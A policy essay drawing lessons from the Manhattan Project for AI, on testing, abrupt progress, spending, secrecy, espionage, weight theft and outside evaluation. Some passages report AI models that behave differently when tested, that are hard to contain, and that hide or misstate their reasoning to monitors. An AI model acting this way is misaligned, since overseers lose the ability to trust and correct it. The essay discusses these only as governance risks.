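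Many developers think they don't need to calculate the danger in advance. OpenAI (2025) describes its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, as grounded in "science-driven assessments, iterative deployment, and continuous refinement". Iterative deployment means releasing a series of increasingly capable systems and learning from each one before releasing the next.

There is a good case for relying on tests. Engineers made most technologies safe by testing them and fixing what failed, often long before they had a complete theory. Castle Bravo also shows that a test can reveal what experts have left out of their calculations. And AI systems vary in capability, so a developer can look for small amounts of deception in a weak model, whereas the atomic scientists had no small-scale way to test whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

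Chicago Pile-1 may be the best example on this side, since measurements during construction made up for a wrong estimate of its size. But Fermi's team also knew how to calculate from those measurements where the danger began. AI companies have plenty of test scores, but they don't know what score would mean that the next model was too dangerous to build. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* similarly argues that a company can't use AI control techniques, which are meant to keep even an untrustworthy model from doing harm, to determine when the risks of automated research have become excessive.

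An AI may also behave differently because someone is testing it. Under OpenAI's guidelines, as Bu describes them, staff should track whether models recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. Physicists could apply laboratory measurements of nitrogen to the open air because nitrogen reacts the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. AI developers can rely on their tests in the same way only if they can show that a model which behaves well during tests will keep doing so afterwards.

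## How abruptly did the bomb arrive, and could a similar project build superintelligence?

The first atomic bombs were thousands of times as powerful as any earlier explosive of the same weight, and the United States built them within three years of starting a serious effort. People who expect superintelligence to arrive suddenly sometimes point to this history, and some American officials want a similar project for AI.

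### The critical pile and the new weapon

Grace warns that people who compare AI with nuclear weapons can confuse two kinds of abruptness. One is that adding a little more uranium to a pile can turn it from almost inert to sustaining a fast-growing chain reaction. The other is that nuclear weapons were a sudden improvement on older explosives. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, but the Nagasaki bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful. The whole bomb weighed almost five tonnes and exploded with the force of about 21,000 tonnes of TNT. Ord puts the figure for the plutonium alone at about three million times the power of TNT.

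AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts this jump in explosive power per unit weight at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. In an illustration by Grace (2015), the weight of explosive that could destroy one tree stump in the year 800 could destroy more than three in the 1930s and about nine thousand a decade later.

Ord finds no such jump in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, AI Impacts estimates that an additional plutonium bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton. Spreading development costs over the first nine bombs raises the nuclear figure to $111,000. The evidence is thin, since the bomb's price comes from an answer the pilot gave an admiral before the Nagasaki flight, and the TNT price excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb.

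How abrupt the bomb looks depends on the measure. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the wartime bombs cost about as much per death as firebombing, and that nuclear weapons were ten times cheaper by 1950. One reader objected to measuring cost at all, because a single aircraft could now do what had taken a whole bombing campaign. A new AI system might likewise be a large advance on one measure and an ordinary improvement on another.

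The bomb's lead over TNT came mainly from the enormous gap between chemical and nuclear energy, with no other source of energy in between. The need for a critical mass explains little of the lead, even if it ruled out weak nuclear weapons. Scientists discovered fission less than seven years before the first test, and Grace points out that even if nuclear weapons had improved gradually over that time, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate.

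Nobody knows of an ingredient that would improve AI as abruptly as nuclear energy increased the power of explosives. A nuclear pile reaching criticality is a closer comparison, but the fact that the bomb was more powerful than TNT is not evidence that AI has a similar threshold.

AI might still improve abruptly for other reasons. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. Four features might help explain the nuclear case: a new physical phenomenon, a huge investment, a late realisation that such weapons were possible, and a threshold. AI clearly shares only the investment. AI companies have been selling weaker versions of their product for years. Nobody had spent years making weaker versions of the bomb, and AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests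 this was because physicists discovered it after it was already worth building.

Transatlantic flight, another of the ten, may be a better precedent. Aircraft became faster and flew further year by year, but they could not compete with ships across the Atlantic until one had the range to cross it in 1919. The record speed for a crossing then rose about fourfold at once. Similarly, AI that steadily improves at research might have a limited effect while it still needs a person at some step, and a much larger effect when it no longer does.

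### What the Manhattan Project took

The American programme took six and a half years from the discovery of fission, but most of the work happened at the end. The government did almost nothing for half a year, spent $15 million over the next three years, and then spent more than a hundred times as much over the last three. Ord puts the total at $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 money, which is as much as nine days of the war cost. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4 per cent of GDP.

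The workforce peaked in June 1944 at a little over 125,000, almost one in every thousand people in the country. Working conditions were bad and many people left, so about half a million worked on the project at some point. Roughly two-thirds of the money and labour went into building the plants, and the rest into running them.

Ord divides the work into "insight", in which very talented people make sudden progress, and "grind", the steady progress that money and less skilled labour can buy. Separating uranium was mostly grind, while the plutonium bomb needed more insight because nobody had built anything like it. Scientific work accounted for only about 8 per cent of the project's cost. The United States could not simply have bought more of it, because few physicists were able enough and other wartime projects, such as radar, needed them too.

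Money can make up for missing insight, but inefficiently. American engineers had trouble with gas centrifuges, which separate uranium isotopes by spinning uranium gas, so they abandoned them and built gigantic plants that used other methods. After the war, small teams got centrifuges working with fairly minor changes, and the machines were about fifty times as efficient as the alternatives.

The project could survive such mistakes because it pursued several approaches at once. It tried different ways of separating uranium while also developing the plutonium bomb, and the United States used both kinds of bomb within three days of each other.

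### Forty times over budget

Scientists badly underestimated the cost. Britain's MAUD Committee (1941), which the government had set up to study the bomb, estimated that a separation plant would cost about £5 million ($20 million). The American plants cost more than forty times as much, according to Ord, and running them cost about seventy times as much per bomb as the committee had expected.

The plants' output was much closer to the plan. The committee wanted a kilogram of uranium-235 a day, and Ord's figures imply that the American plants were making nearly that much by the end of the war. But each bomb used five or six times as much uranium as the committee had expected.

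American cost estimates rose as the work advanced. In November 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) expected the separation plant to cost $50 million to $100 million, and everything else about $30 million. A year later Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, put the whole programme at about $400 million. Bush (1942) added in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* that nobody could estimate the exact amount because so many factors were unknown.

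| | Cost | Expected or actual date |
|---|---|---|
| MAUD Committee, 1941 | $20 million for the separation plant | material for the first bomb by the end of 1943 |
| National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | $80–130 million in all | bombs in three or four years |
| Bush, December 1942 | about $400 million in all | a "good chance" of regular production by mid-1945 |
| What happened | $1.83 billion in all | first bomb in July 1945 |

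American forecasts of how long the bomb would take were far more accurate than forecasts of what it would cost. This was partly because the government could spend more whenever some of the work fell behind, so mistakes raised the cost instead of delaying the bomb. An AI project could do the same only if money could solve the problems delaying it.

### Is AI on the runway?

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, use "runway" for the stage at which money and engineering can solve the remaining problems. By then researchers have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and can divide the rest of the work among teams working in parallel. A government could then finish within a few years what would otherwise take more than a decade. Levin and Maas are considering projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that at least matches people at every mental task and might soon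 lead to superintelligence.

Spending heavily before the necessary scientific discoveries have been made would achieve little. Levin and Maas argue that even if the United States had devoted 40 per cent of its GDP to military nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably not have had a bomb by 1935. Fission was still undiscovered, so nobody would have known what to spend the money on.

In 2020 Levin and Maas thought that AI had probably not reached its runway. They acknowledged that it might have done so unnoticed, or that there might be no runway because one last insight would suddenly turn existing computers into AGI. Part of their evidence was that no AI laboratory had funding of even a few billion dollars a year. They reasoned that rich technology companies would be spending far more if the route were clear. Those companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres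 and other facilities, so the same reasoning suggests that AI is on the runway or close to it.

Spending is only indirect evidence, however. Levin and Maas also ask whether:

- researchers have a list of the problems that remain;
- they know how much progress a given amount of computing power or data will buy;
- progress depends more on equipment than on rare talent;
- several approaches can go ahead at once;
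- experiments give quick results;
- laboratories and governments behave as if the goal is within reach.

In late 2026, AI meets most of these conditions at least partly. Progress depends heavily on expensive equipment. Many software experiments give quick results, although training a new model from scratch takes months. Developers can predict fairly well how much extra compute will improve a model's ability to predict text, but not exactly which skills it will gain. Kaplan thinks better algorithms produced most of the recent progress at Anthropic, which suggests that a project would need to buy more than larger training runs. Several companies are working at once, but they use similar methods, so one dead end could stop them all.

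The weakest part of the case is that there is no agreed list of the problems that remain between today's models and superintelligence. The list is clearer for AI that can do AI research, which would have to choose experiments, write the code, run the tests and interpret the results. METR found in October that AI still needed human help with the most important parts of training. AI may therefore be approaching automated research, even though nobody has listed the problems that would remain after it.

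Levin and Maas assume that companies can buy hardware but cannot reliably buy discoveries. If AI could do the research, however, a company could get more researchers by buying more chips, and some of what Ord calls insight would become grind. This would still have limits, because copies of an AI might duplicate one another's work or all miss the same idea.

Governments and companies can also be wrong about how close a technology is. The US defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on what people would now call AGI, decades too early. Investors in 2026 may be wrong about superintelligence too, or may be spending mainly because they expect less capable AI to be profitable.

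### Was the bomb an easier problem?

*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (Martin and Halina, 2019) argued that a crash programme suited the bomb because scientists had already done the hard theoretical work. The project could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics. It also had a well-defined goal, and after the Trinity test everyone involved knew they had reached it. Researchers have no comparable understanding of the principles of intelligence, and they do not agree on what would count as AGI.

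The physics was less settled than this suggests. In November 1941 the National Academy of Sciences could say only that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235. Thirteen months later, Bush raised the planned amount from 5–10 kilograms to 15–25 and warned that it was still not absolutely certain the uranium would explode. But the physicists knew what they needed to measure, and each new measurement narrowed the range.

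AI companies have made rapid progress without an agreed theory of intelligence. They can improve a model by trial and error if they have a good test of what they want, and Martin and Halina accept that such tests exist for narrow tasks such as chess. AI research may be one of those tasks, at least in part, because developers can measure whether a new training method produces a more capable model. The lack of a theory is therefore a weaker reason to doubt that a project could build superintelligence than to doubt that it could do so safely. No test like Trinity would show that a superintelligence had the goals its developers intended.

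Martin and Halina also doubted that anyone would spend as much on AI as the United States had spent on the bomb. They thought the whole world might spend that much over several decades, but that estimate has turned out to be far too low.

### How does the spending compare?

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). If US GDP is roughly $32 trillion, the total of up to $740 billion is about 2.3 per cent of it, nearly six times the Manhattan Project's peak share of about 0.4 per cent. Each company's plan alone exceeds that share. Levin and Maas had expected that private companies could not afford to spend on that scale.

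However, these plans cover much more than AI research. They include data centres that run AI for paying customers, ordinary cloud computing, and Amazon's warehouses and delivery network. Some of the money pays for facilities outside the United States. Capital spending also leaves out most researchers' salaries. The Manhattan Project likewise spent far more on factories than on science, but it built those factories to make bombs. If a little over a sixth of the four companies' capital spending went towards developing better AI, that part would match the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP.

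A government would struggle to speed up AI the way the United States sped up the bomb in 1942, by raising spending more than a hundredfold from a very low level. Multiplying the $740 billion spent on AI by a hundred would bring it to more than twice US GDP.

The government could instead combine the companies' resources. If it pooled the chips of four equally large AI companies for one training run, the project would have four times as much compute as any one of them, or two doublings. Effective training compute was doubling about every three months in early 2025, so at that pace the merger would be worth about six months of progress. The project might gain more if the companies also shared their best methods, and less if their staff worked badly together.

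### Proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. It wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give the industry's orders the highest priority for supplies, much as the bomb project had received top wartime priority in 1942. The commission treated AGI as something the United States should race to acquire, although nobody had shown how to build or control it.

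President Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project when he launched the Genesis Mission by executive order a year later, but the mission's goal is to use AI to speed up research in fields such as energy, materials and biotechnology. The order directs the Department of Energy to bring together government supercomputers and scientific data for this work. Such a programme could produce important discoveries without any attempt to build superintelligence.

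The historian Adam Tooze (2026) rejects the comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, the Arabic version of a *Financial Times* column. He points out that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not humanity, a danger that arose only with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. More importantly, he argues, the Manhattan Project was a government programme, whereas AI grew out of private companies that made search engines and sold advertising. He describes AI's leaders as business people with enormous conflicts of interest who increasingly depend on Wall Street for money. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) adds that historical analogies tend to reassure people because they already know how the past events turned out. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI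 policy.

Private companies also did much of the work on the bomb, and the 125,000 people working on it at its peak were contractors' employees. But the government chose the goal and took the financial risk. In 1942, Bush recommended that it pay for all the contractors' work and protect them against any loss. AI companies and their investors put up most of the money and expect to keep the profits. A president could have ended the Manhattan Project by cutting off its funds, but stopping AI development would require a law or some other power over companies that can fund their own work.

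## Could an intelligence explosion be kept secret?

A government can regulate, join or stop a project only if it knows the project exists. Despite its size, the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from the Axis powers, the American public and most of Congress, but Soviet intelligence knew about it years before Hiroshima.

The Manhattan Project's leaders had three things to hide: that an atomic bomb was possible, how to build one, and that the United States was building one. They hid some of these more successfully than others, and AI companies are in a different position on each.

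### Hiding that a bomb was possible

Leo Szilard gave his patent on the neutron chain reaction to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep the idea secret. Ord knows of only one other person who had the idea before 1939, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau. News that uranium undergoes fission became public in January 1939. Szilard wanted to ask Enrico Fermi and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie to keep quiet about what might follow, but a bad cold delayed him. Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each independently thought of a chain reaction within about a week.

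Szilard eventually persuaded Fermi not to publish, but Joliot-Curie's team published two papers in *Nature*. The second, on 22 April, showed that fission releases enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. A week later German scientists held a secret meeting on fission, and the German war office started a project immediately afterwards. If Joliot-Curie had agreed to wait, the delay would probably have been short, because three people had had the same idea within a week and others would soon have had it too.

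Governments still didn't know whether a bomb was affordable. Ord compares their position to an auction in which the losers also pay, because a government that spent too little would lose what it had spent and get no weapon. The United States could not use the bomb on Hiroshima without revealing that it worked. This removed the doubt for everyone, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme at once.

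AI companies openly discuss the idea that AI might improve AI, so it is too late to hide it. But people outside a company may not know whether the process keeps accelerating. If one company found that it did, that company would know that a very large investment would succeed, as only the Americans and their allies knew for certain between the Trinity test and Hiroshima.

### Hiding how to build one

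Szilard did better with technical results. He persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and they never corrected the mistake. They relied instead on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. But Fermi's silence may not have made the difference, because Soviet physicists published accurate measurements of graphite in a prominent American journal in 1940, and the Germans apparently didn't notice.

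In May 1940 the American physicist Louis Turner sent Szilard a draft about a new element, now called plutonium, that might work in a bomb. Szilard asked him to delay publication, and Turner agreed. German scientists had the same idea by July, and British scientists had it early the next year. Soviet scientists didn't have it until spies told them in 1943, so of these three countries, Turner's silence probably delayed only the Soviet Union. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 studies, Katja Grace judged that Szilard's secrecy campaign had limited or ambiguous success at best.

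The US government itself published much of the remaining information. General Groves expected scientists to talk once they went home after the war, so he commissioned a public account to make clear what they could and couldn't discuss. The government released this account, the Smyth Report, within a week of Hiroshima. It covered uranium separation, reactors and plutonium production, but left out implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb to squeeze plutonium.

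The first version also contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which some fission products absorb enough neutrons to shut a reactor down. Officials had meant to keep this secret, so they removed the sentence from the second version. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, noticed the sentence was missing and realised that the problem was important.

Ord thinks the report otherwise did little more for the Soviets than confirm what their spies had told them. The historian Michael Gordin thinks it was more useful. *Red Cloud at Dawn*, his book on the first Soviet bomb, describes the report as a checklist of problems to solve and a textbook for the thousands of engineers who joined the Soviet project. Gordin may be right, since even a government with excellent spies can't safely show stolen papers to thousands of people.

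### The Soviet spies

Soviet spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. The most important spies were two physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall. Fuchs was a German communist who had fled to Britain and came to Los Alamos with the British team. Hall was 19 when he offered to help the Soviet Union. Both supplied the design of the implosion bomb, and David Greenglass, a machinist, added details of the explosives that squeezed the plutonium.

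*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of what this history might mean for AI, explains why having two sources helped the Soviet project. The project's leaders feared that the documents might be American disinformation, and some expected to be executed if the first test failed. Two matching descriptions made them confident enough to copy the American design, which they tested in August 1949.

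Ord reports that historians often credit the spies with saving the Soviet programme one to two years. David Holloway, who wrote the most thorough English-language study of the programme, thought the country could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them, which implies a saving of two to three years. Gordin doubts that they saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they received. All these numbers are informed guesses, but the true figure is probably above zero, since checking a design is normally easier than inventing one.

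Even Gordin agrees that the spies reduced uncertainty, which could have mattered as much as saving time. In 1948 Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared that the United States would intervene. By 1950 he had a bomb and agreed to back the invasion, partly because he thought the bomb would deter the Americans.

### Hiding that a project existed

Soviet scientists came to suspect that there was an American bomb project when they noticed that the names of prominent physicists and chemists had stopped appearing in scientific journals. Ord doubts that the United States could realistically have avoided giving this clue, because it could keep the results out of print only by stopping the scientists from publishing.

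The project's security officers were also focused on other people. Groves worried that Congress would discover the enormous budget and cut it off. After the war, he testified that his security system was mainly meant to prevent careless leaks, not to catch disloyal staff. The FBI and army intelligence, which shared the job of finding spies, were hostile to each other. The project would also have lost some of its best scientists if it had excluded everyone with communist sympathies.

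The Soviet Union was much more relaxed about hiding its project, perhaps because it was behind and had less to lose. When the physicist Anatoli Alexandrov got lost on his first visit to the Moscow laboratory, he asked some children for directions, and one told him it was "over the fence where they're making the atomic bomb".

### How long did secrets last?

Ord gives the years in which five countries first had each of three nuclear technologies:

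| | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 1952 | 1960 | 1964 |
| Fusion (hydrogen) bomb | 1952 | 1953* | 1957 | 1968 | 1967 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 1968† | 1985 | 1971 |

*\* The 1953 Soviet test got most of its power from fission. The first true Soviet fusion bomb followed in 1955.*
*† Britain bought Polaris missiles from the United States.*

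These gaps are a poor measure of how long secrets lasted, because a country also had to want the weapon, pay for it and find the uranium. The Smyth Report was available in France from 1945, but France didn't test its first bomb until 1960.

To estimate how fast ideas leak, Ord looks instead at when the spies delivered them. He concludes that an AI project's key ideas would leak in roughly two months to two years, even if its security matched that of Los Alamos. The British government's July 1941 MAUD report on the bomb fits the short end, since a summary reached Moscow that September. The plutonium route fits the long end, since American chemists isolated the element in early 1941 and the Soviets learned in March 1943 that reactors could produce it for a bomb.

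Ord uses this estimate to argue against a plan in which a project first makes its AI more powerful and turns to safety just before reaching general intelligence. If the project's ideas leaked within months, its rivals would be close behind and it would have almost no time left for safety work. He therefore wants research on safety and capabilities to proceed together.

Ord takes seriously the objection that the Soviet success was exceptional. The Soviet Union had built large spy networks before the war, and its ideology attracted educated people worldwide. At Cambridge alone, about 150 people belonged to communist cells. No government has that appeal today. Ord suggests that a belief in open technology could motivate people to leak instead, and *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds nationalism and money as motives. Money may matter more now because private companies do most AI research,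 and the penalties for stealing from a company are lower than those for betraying a state in wartime.

The objection is weaker than it looks, because the other powers did not try nearly as hard as the Soviet Union. Britain and the United States did little spying on the German programme until after D-Day, although they feared it enough to bomb and sabotage its heavy water supply. The one determined attempt to steal atomic secrets, by the Soviet Union, succeeded with spies who made up less than 0.1 per cent of the Manhattan Project's workforce.

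A bigger weakness in Ord's argument is the inference that leaked ideas would produce close rivals. Fuchs gave the Soviets a very detailed account of the implosion bomb in October 1945, but they did not test their copy until almost four years later. They still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract the plutonium. An AI company that stole a training method would similarly need enough chips to use it, although many of the likely thieves already have plenty.

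### Why a fast takeoff changes the answer

A leak that takes six months is fast compared with a rivalry that lasts decades. But if the decisive part of an intelligence explosion lasted three months, the rival would get the leaked idea three months after that part had ended. A leak that took two months would leave the rival one month to understand the idea, train a model and catch up.

The gap also depends on how quickly the leader's AI is improving. If its capability doubles every year, a rival that obtains everything the leader had six months ago is behind by a factor of only about 1.4. If it doubles every month, the same six-month delay leaves the rival behind by a factor of 64, and even a two-month delay leaves it behind by a factor of four.

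A fast takeoff would therefore protect the leading project's advantage even if its security were no better than that of Los Alamos. This applies only to discoveries made during the takeoff. Earlier methods would have had time to spread, so several companies might still start their own intelligence explosions from nearly the same point and within weeks of one another.

Ord's advice would still hold in a fast takeoff, but for a different reason. The leader's own systems would be changing so quickly that it would have little time for safety work, even if no rival were close.

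Speed would also make an intelligence explosion easier to hide. The Manhattan Project had to stay secret for years, much longer than an explosion that took three months. METR's assessment of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic took eleven weeks, so an equally careful investigation that began on the first day of such an explosion would finish only about two weeks before the explosion ended. Investigators would need access beforehand and would have to report while the explosion was under way.

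### What can outsiders see?

Some parts of AI development are hard to hide. Data centres are large buildings that use a great deal of electricity, chips come from a few manufacturers, and public companies tell investors what they spend. Anyone can follow senior researchers from one employer to another and test the models that companies release. But these signs leave important questions open:

| What outsiders can see | What they may still not know |
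|---|---|
| Data centres and their electricity use | how much of the computing goes to research and how much to customers |
| Chip purchases | how efficiently the company's software uses the chips |
| Staff moves | what the new staff are working on, and how much of it AI does |
| Released models | how much stronger the unreleased models are |

An intelligence explosion that needed new chips or factories would be visible in the same way as a bomb programme, because people would see construction, shipments and unusual demand for materials. An explosion that came only from better software could run on chips a company already owned. Outsiders who did not inspect the data centre might see no change in the building or its power use.

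Even the visible signs can mislead. If Kaplan is right about Anthropic's training compute, people who watched the hardware overestimated the size of the training runs and didn't realize how good the algorithms were. Silence is also less informative than it was in the 1940s. The physicists' silence was conspicuous because they normally published their work, whereas AI companies already keep many of their best methods confidential.

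The largest gap concerns unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes internal models at both companies as far more powerful than anything they have released. The sources said these models were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees want future frontier models kept for internal use only. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company must also control its own training and use of the model.

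Keeping models internal could reduce misuse by customers, but outsiders would lose one of their main ways to track progress. A company might then use a series of increasingly strong models for its own research while the public saw only the last one it had released. Companies now decide how long to delay a release for commercial and safety reasons, but that delay would then also determine how out of date everyone else's knowledge was.

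So far the companies have not completely hidden how powerful their internal models are. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Mills notes that unreleased models also caused some of the industry's most serious security incidents. Outsiders also learned about these models from employees who were worried enough to talk to a reporter.

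Employees may be the least dependable of these sources during an intelligence explosion. Fuchs and Hall could pass on secrets because the Manhattan Project needed thousands of people, some of whom disagreed with its leaders. If AI did most of the research, a company could run the decisive phase with a small, carefully chosen staff, leaving fewer people who could be recruited as spies or might warn the public.

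### Stealing a whole model

A thief who copies an AI model's weights has the finished product and needs only computers to run it, whereas someone who stole the complete plans of an atomic bomb still had to build the factories to make one.

The file is small despite the investment behind it. A model with a trillion learned numbers, stored in two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Copying it at a gigabit a second would take about four and a half hours. Companies can slow this down by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the file. At ten megabits a second, copying it would take more than 18 days, which gives security staff much longer to notice.

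Stolen weights also include knowledge that ordinary spies find hard to steal. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* points out that good researchers rely on taste, a sense of which problems are worth pursuing, and that they can't easily write it down. A rival would normally have to hire the researchers to get it. But if a model has learned to do AI research well, its judgement is in its weights, so anyone who copies them gets that judgement too.

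A thief who stole only the weights would have the result of training but not the code and data that produced it, so the original company might still be better at making the next model. During a fast takeoff, the stolen copy would also go out of date within weeks. But it would be most valuable then, because a rival with enough chips could use thousands of copies to develop a successor and start its own feedback loop.

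This is partly why Anthropic gave the security of its weights as a reason for delaying its next model. A thief might be less careful than the original developer. It might remove the model's restrictions, skip the safety work and, after taking such a risk, feel certain that it was in a race.

### Outside evaluators and redactions

Companies can also let a few outsiders see what they keep from everyone else. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested the safety of each other's models, but according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025), these models were publicly available. The arrangements of late 2026 go much further. In October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic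 cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreed terms with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask these evaluators to delay publication.

In its assessment of Anthropic, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but not most of its best evidence, which Anthropic said could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions, it said, were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. American officials had the same problem when they cut a sentence from the Smyth Report, although METR openly marked its redactions.

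The conclusion may itself help rivals, much as Hiroshima did by showing that an atomic bomb was possible. Readers of the assessment learned that heavy use of AI in research was probably benefiting a leading company, and Mowshowitz writes that it persuaded many people to expect faster progress. Anthropic could withhold its methods, but competitors would still learn from any meaningful finding METR published that the methods were worth looking for.

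Readers had already depended on METR's inside access to learn how close Anthropic thought AI was to doubling the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, the company put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that it had passed that mark. METR, which had read both versions, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

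Politicians have so far had less access than METR. On 27 November a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full assessment. White (2026), who runs the company's business in the UK and Ireland, refused a week later, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that the company could share the document in confidence, and asked for it by 11 December. He also wrote that the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. The deadline was five weeks after METR published its findings. A delay of that length is tolerable at the current pace, but it would take up more than a third of a three-month explosion.

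### Announcing a discovery and withholding the method

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a dangerous discovery while trying to keep its details secret. They announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government first. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these findings led to a warning from the National Security Agency three days before the announcement. The companies did not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries.

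Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it described two attacks in detail in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One significantly weakened a digital signature scheme called HAWK, and the other worked against a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected systems in use, so publishing the details put nobody in immediate danger.

The December statement gives attackers a reason to search for the weaknesses and some idea of where to look. They now know that the weaknesses exist, are in the mathematics, and do not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies accepted this risk because people who run computer systems would not know to move to safer cryptography unless they were told. The method itself may not stay secret for long. Two companies found weaknesses independently in recent months, and the companies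 warn in the statement that "American labs are not the only research labs".

The case is encouraging because two competitors told a government about a dangerous discovery and coordinated their public statements. But it is weaker evidence that a company would disclose an intelligence explosion. A flaw in cryptography threatens the companies' own systems as well as everyone else's, and fixing it requires other people to act. A company that discovered how to make its AI improve much faster would gain from saying nothing, and it could tell itself that silence was also safer because disclosure would help less careful rivals.

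### The costs of secrecy

That argument for silence is often sound. Publishing a method that makes AI research much faster would spread the danger more than control it. But secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find a company's mistakes. The physicists who calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere had no outside reviewers. Similarly, an AI company that hides how it trained a model prevents independent researchers from checking whether the model has the goals the company thinks it has.

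Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning, or write out a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. This makes secrecy more worrying, because a company could be hiding a system that it doesn't properly understand itself. If more people studied the system, someone would be more likely to notice that its reasoning was hidden or misleading.

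Secrecy also damages trust between rivals, as Allan Dafoe and Waqar Zaidi argue in a study of early nuclear diplomacy that Hatz reviews. Niels Bohr opposed scientific secrecy for a similar reason and later proposed telling the Soviets about the bomb before its use. Spying can reduce that trust further. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, the 1946 discovery that the British physicist Alan Nunn May had spied for the Soviet Union may have reduced the chance of putting nuclear weapons under international control.

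A project that knows little about its rivals may also overestimate their progress. American and British scientists raced against a German bomb that was never close to completion, and Einstein later said that he would not have written to Roosevelt if he had known. A reader of the espionage study made the same point about AI: companies without reliable information will err on the side of assuming that their competitors are at least level with them, so they will spend as little time on safety as they can. Perfect secrecy could therefore prevent the leader from benefiting from its lead, because it would not know it was ahead.

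The historian Alex Wellerstein warns that controls on information are much easier to introduce than to remove. AI companies could limit this problem by agreeing in advance to always disclose certain facts, such as how capable their strongest internal model is and how much of their research AI does. Governments could use these facts to judge whether an explosion might be starting, provided that someone with access could confirm what the companies disclosed, and rivals would not learn how to build the model.

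## What would be gained by getting there first?

In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote a memorandum telling the British government that an atomic bomb was practical. They doubted that Britain could use one, because the wind would spread radioactive material and kill large numbers of civilians. They still recommended building it, because Germany might be developing the same weapon, no practical shelter would protect people from it, and the best reply they could think of was for Britain to have its own. Frisch later explained that the idea was fairly obvious, so some German scientists had very probably had it too.

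Frisch and Peierls argued for the bomb as a deterrent, so on their reasoning Britain didn't need to build the first one, as long as it had one early enough to stop Germany from using its own. People who want to reach superintelligence first usually think more is at stake than that, because the winner might be able to disarm everyone else before they caught up.

### Reasons for building something dangerous

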